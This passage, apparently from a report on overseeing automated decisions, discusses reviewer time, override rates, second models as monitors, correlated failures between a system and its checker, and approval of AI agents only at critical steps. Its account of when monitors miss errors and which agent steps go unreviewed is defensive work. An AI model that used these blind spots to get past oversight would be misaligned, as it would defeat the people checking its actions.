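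One measure is the time reviewers spend on each case, counted only while they have it open. The average can hide very short reviews. If half the cases take ten minutes and the other half take ten seconds, the average is just over five minutes. Managers should look at the shortest times and ask what a person could have read in them. An analyst who approves a payment in four seconds without opening the customer's history did not use that history. But if managers set a minimum time, analysts would soon learn to leave files open while they do something else.

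The other measure is the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. It means little until the bank compares it with the software's error rate, estimated from an audit. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and f the share of right ones that they reject by mistake, the override rate is

e × d + (1 − e) × f.

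Suppose that the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If reviewers override only 20, they must have accepted at least 80 errors. If they override 100, they may have caught every error, but overriding 100 cases at random would catch only about ten. An override rate below the error rate therefore proves that reviewers are missing errors, but a matching rate does not show how many they catch. Spanish police followed VioGén in 95% of cases, so they must have accepted some wrong ratings if the system was wrong more than 5% of the time.

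### A second model as monitor

In the earlier example, the bank's model misses 1,000 frauds a day among the 9.9 million payments it passes. Randomly auditing 1,000 of those payments each day would find about one fraud every ten days. A second model could score all of them and send analysts only the 1,000 most suspicious. If 260 of these were frauds, analysts would find 26% of the frauds the first model had missed in 83 hours of review. The bank would still need the random audit to estimate how many frauds both models missed.

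As with the earlier screening of alerts, this works less well if both models fail on the same cases. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for AI systems that write and check software, and the same formula applies here. Let b be the chance that the first system gets a particular case wrong and t the chance that the second misses the error. Both vary from case to case. The share of cases in which an error escapes both is

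average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 4,000 of the bank's 5,000 daily frauds are of familiar kinds and 1,000 are new. Each model misses the following numbers of frauds, again using invented rates.

| | Frauds | First model misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4,000 | 5%, or 200 | 10% of those, or 20 |
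| New | 1,000 | 80%, or 800 | 90% of those, or 720 |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,000 | 740 |

Tested alone on all 5,000 frauds, the second model would miss 26%. An engineer who assumed independence would expect it to miss 260 of the first model's 1,000 errors, but it misses 740. Ghanem proposes dividing the second system's miss rate on the first one's errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. Here the ratio is 74% to 26%, or about 2.8, while a ratio of 1 would indicate independence.

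Two findings that Ghanem cites give good reason to expect ratios above 1. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Goel and colleagues found that AI models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve. But Ghanem treats his own larger claim, that AI systems which build, defend and test software fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured.

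Breast screening provides a partial test with people as the first system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one AI system gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which screening had not caught. Some of those may not have been visible at the time. The system still had value as a second check because it flagged nearly half of them. An older version had flagged 87.1% and 45.0%, so the newer one had improved only on the cancers that people already found.

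A monitor helps more if it uses different evidence from the system it checks. Comparing the orders entering and leaving Knight Capital's router, for instance, would have needed no learned model. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial in which software scores every mammogram. Women whose mammogram appeared clear but scored in the top 6.9% may join, and half of those who do are assigned an MRI scan. The scan provides new evidence, whereas a radiologist who looked at the same mammogram again might well miss the same tumour.

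Evidence from live use is limited. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of methods for monitoring, auditing and governing AI systems. Many of the studies proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic working conditions.

### Approval only at critical steps

AI agents pose the same problem of attention because they make many requests for approval. On 22 January 2026, Singapore's government published guidance for organisations that use such agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by its digital ministry, MDDI. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework includes a warning about automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it has worked well before.

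An opinion piece in Digi.no, a Norwegian technology publication, describes an approach in which people approve an agent's actions only at critical and irreversible steps, instead of watching continuously. Technical limits restrict what the agent can do between these steps, and other agents monitor its behaviour and raise an alert if something looks wrong.

If an agent makes 300 requests in a session and a proper check takes two minutes, checking all of them takes ten hours, while checking only the five critical ones takes ten minutes. But the critical requests are hard to recognise, and a list of dangerous commands is not enough, as Zhong and colleagues' example of the setup script showed. The limits on the agent have to make the unapproved steps harmless or reversible, for instance by having it work on a copy of the user's files and ask for approval before it replaces the originals.

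The framework is guidance and does not test whether the approach works. Turan's model supports sparing reviewers routine requests, but only under its assumptions about fatigue. The approach also helps little with instant payments, where the payment itself is the irreversible step.

### Errors that appeals can find

The people affected by decisions can also act as reviewers, at no cost to the organisation until they complain. Even with a legal right to appeal, they can contest only the decisions they know about, so appeals give a distorted picture of an organisation's errors.

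Suppose the online marketplace wrongly suspends 1,000 sellers and wrongly pushes another 1,000 so far down its search results that they lose most of their customers. All the suspended sellers know what happened. If 40% of them appeal and reviewers uphold 80% of the appeals, the company finds 320 errors. In the second group, perhaps 10% realise that software lowered their ranking, and the rest blame a slow month. If 20% of those who realise complain, and reviewers again uphold 80%, the company finds 16 errors.

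Successful appeals make wrongful suspensions look 20 times as common as wrongful demotions, although the two are equally common. The company could partly correct this distortion by telling sellers when it demotes them and giving them the main reason and a way to object. It would then receive more complaints and might appear to be making more mistakes.

People are unlikely to appeal decisions that benefit them, even when they are fully informed of those decisions. A dishonest seller whom the software wrongly clears has no reason to object, and the customers may not know they have been cheated. The company can find these errors only by investigating customers' reports and by checking a sample of the sellers its software took no action against.
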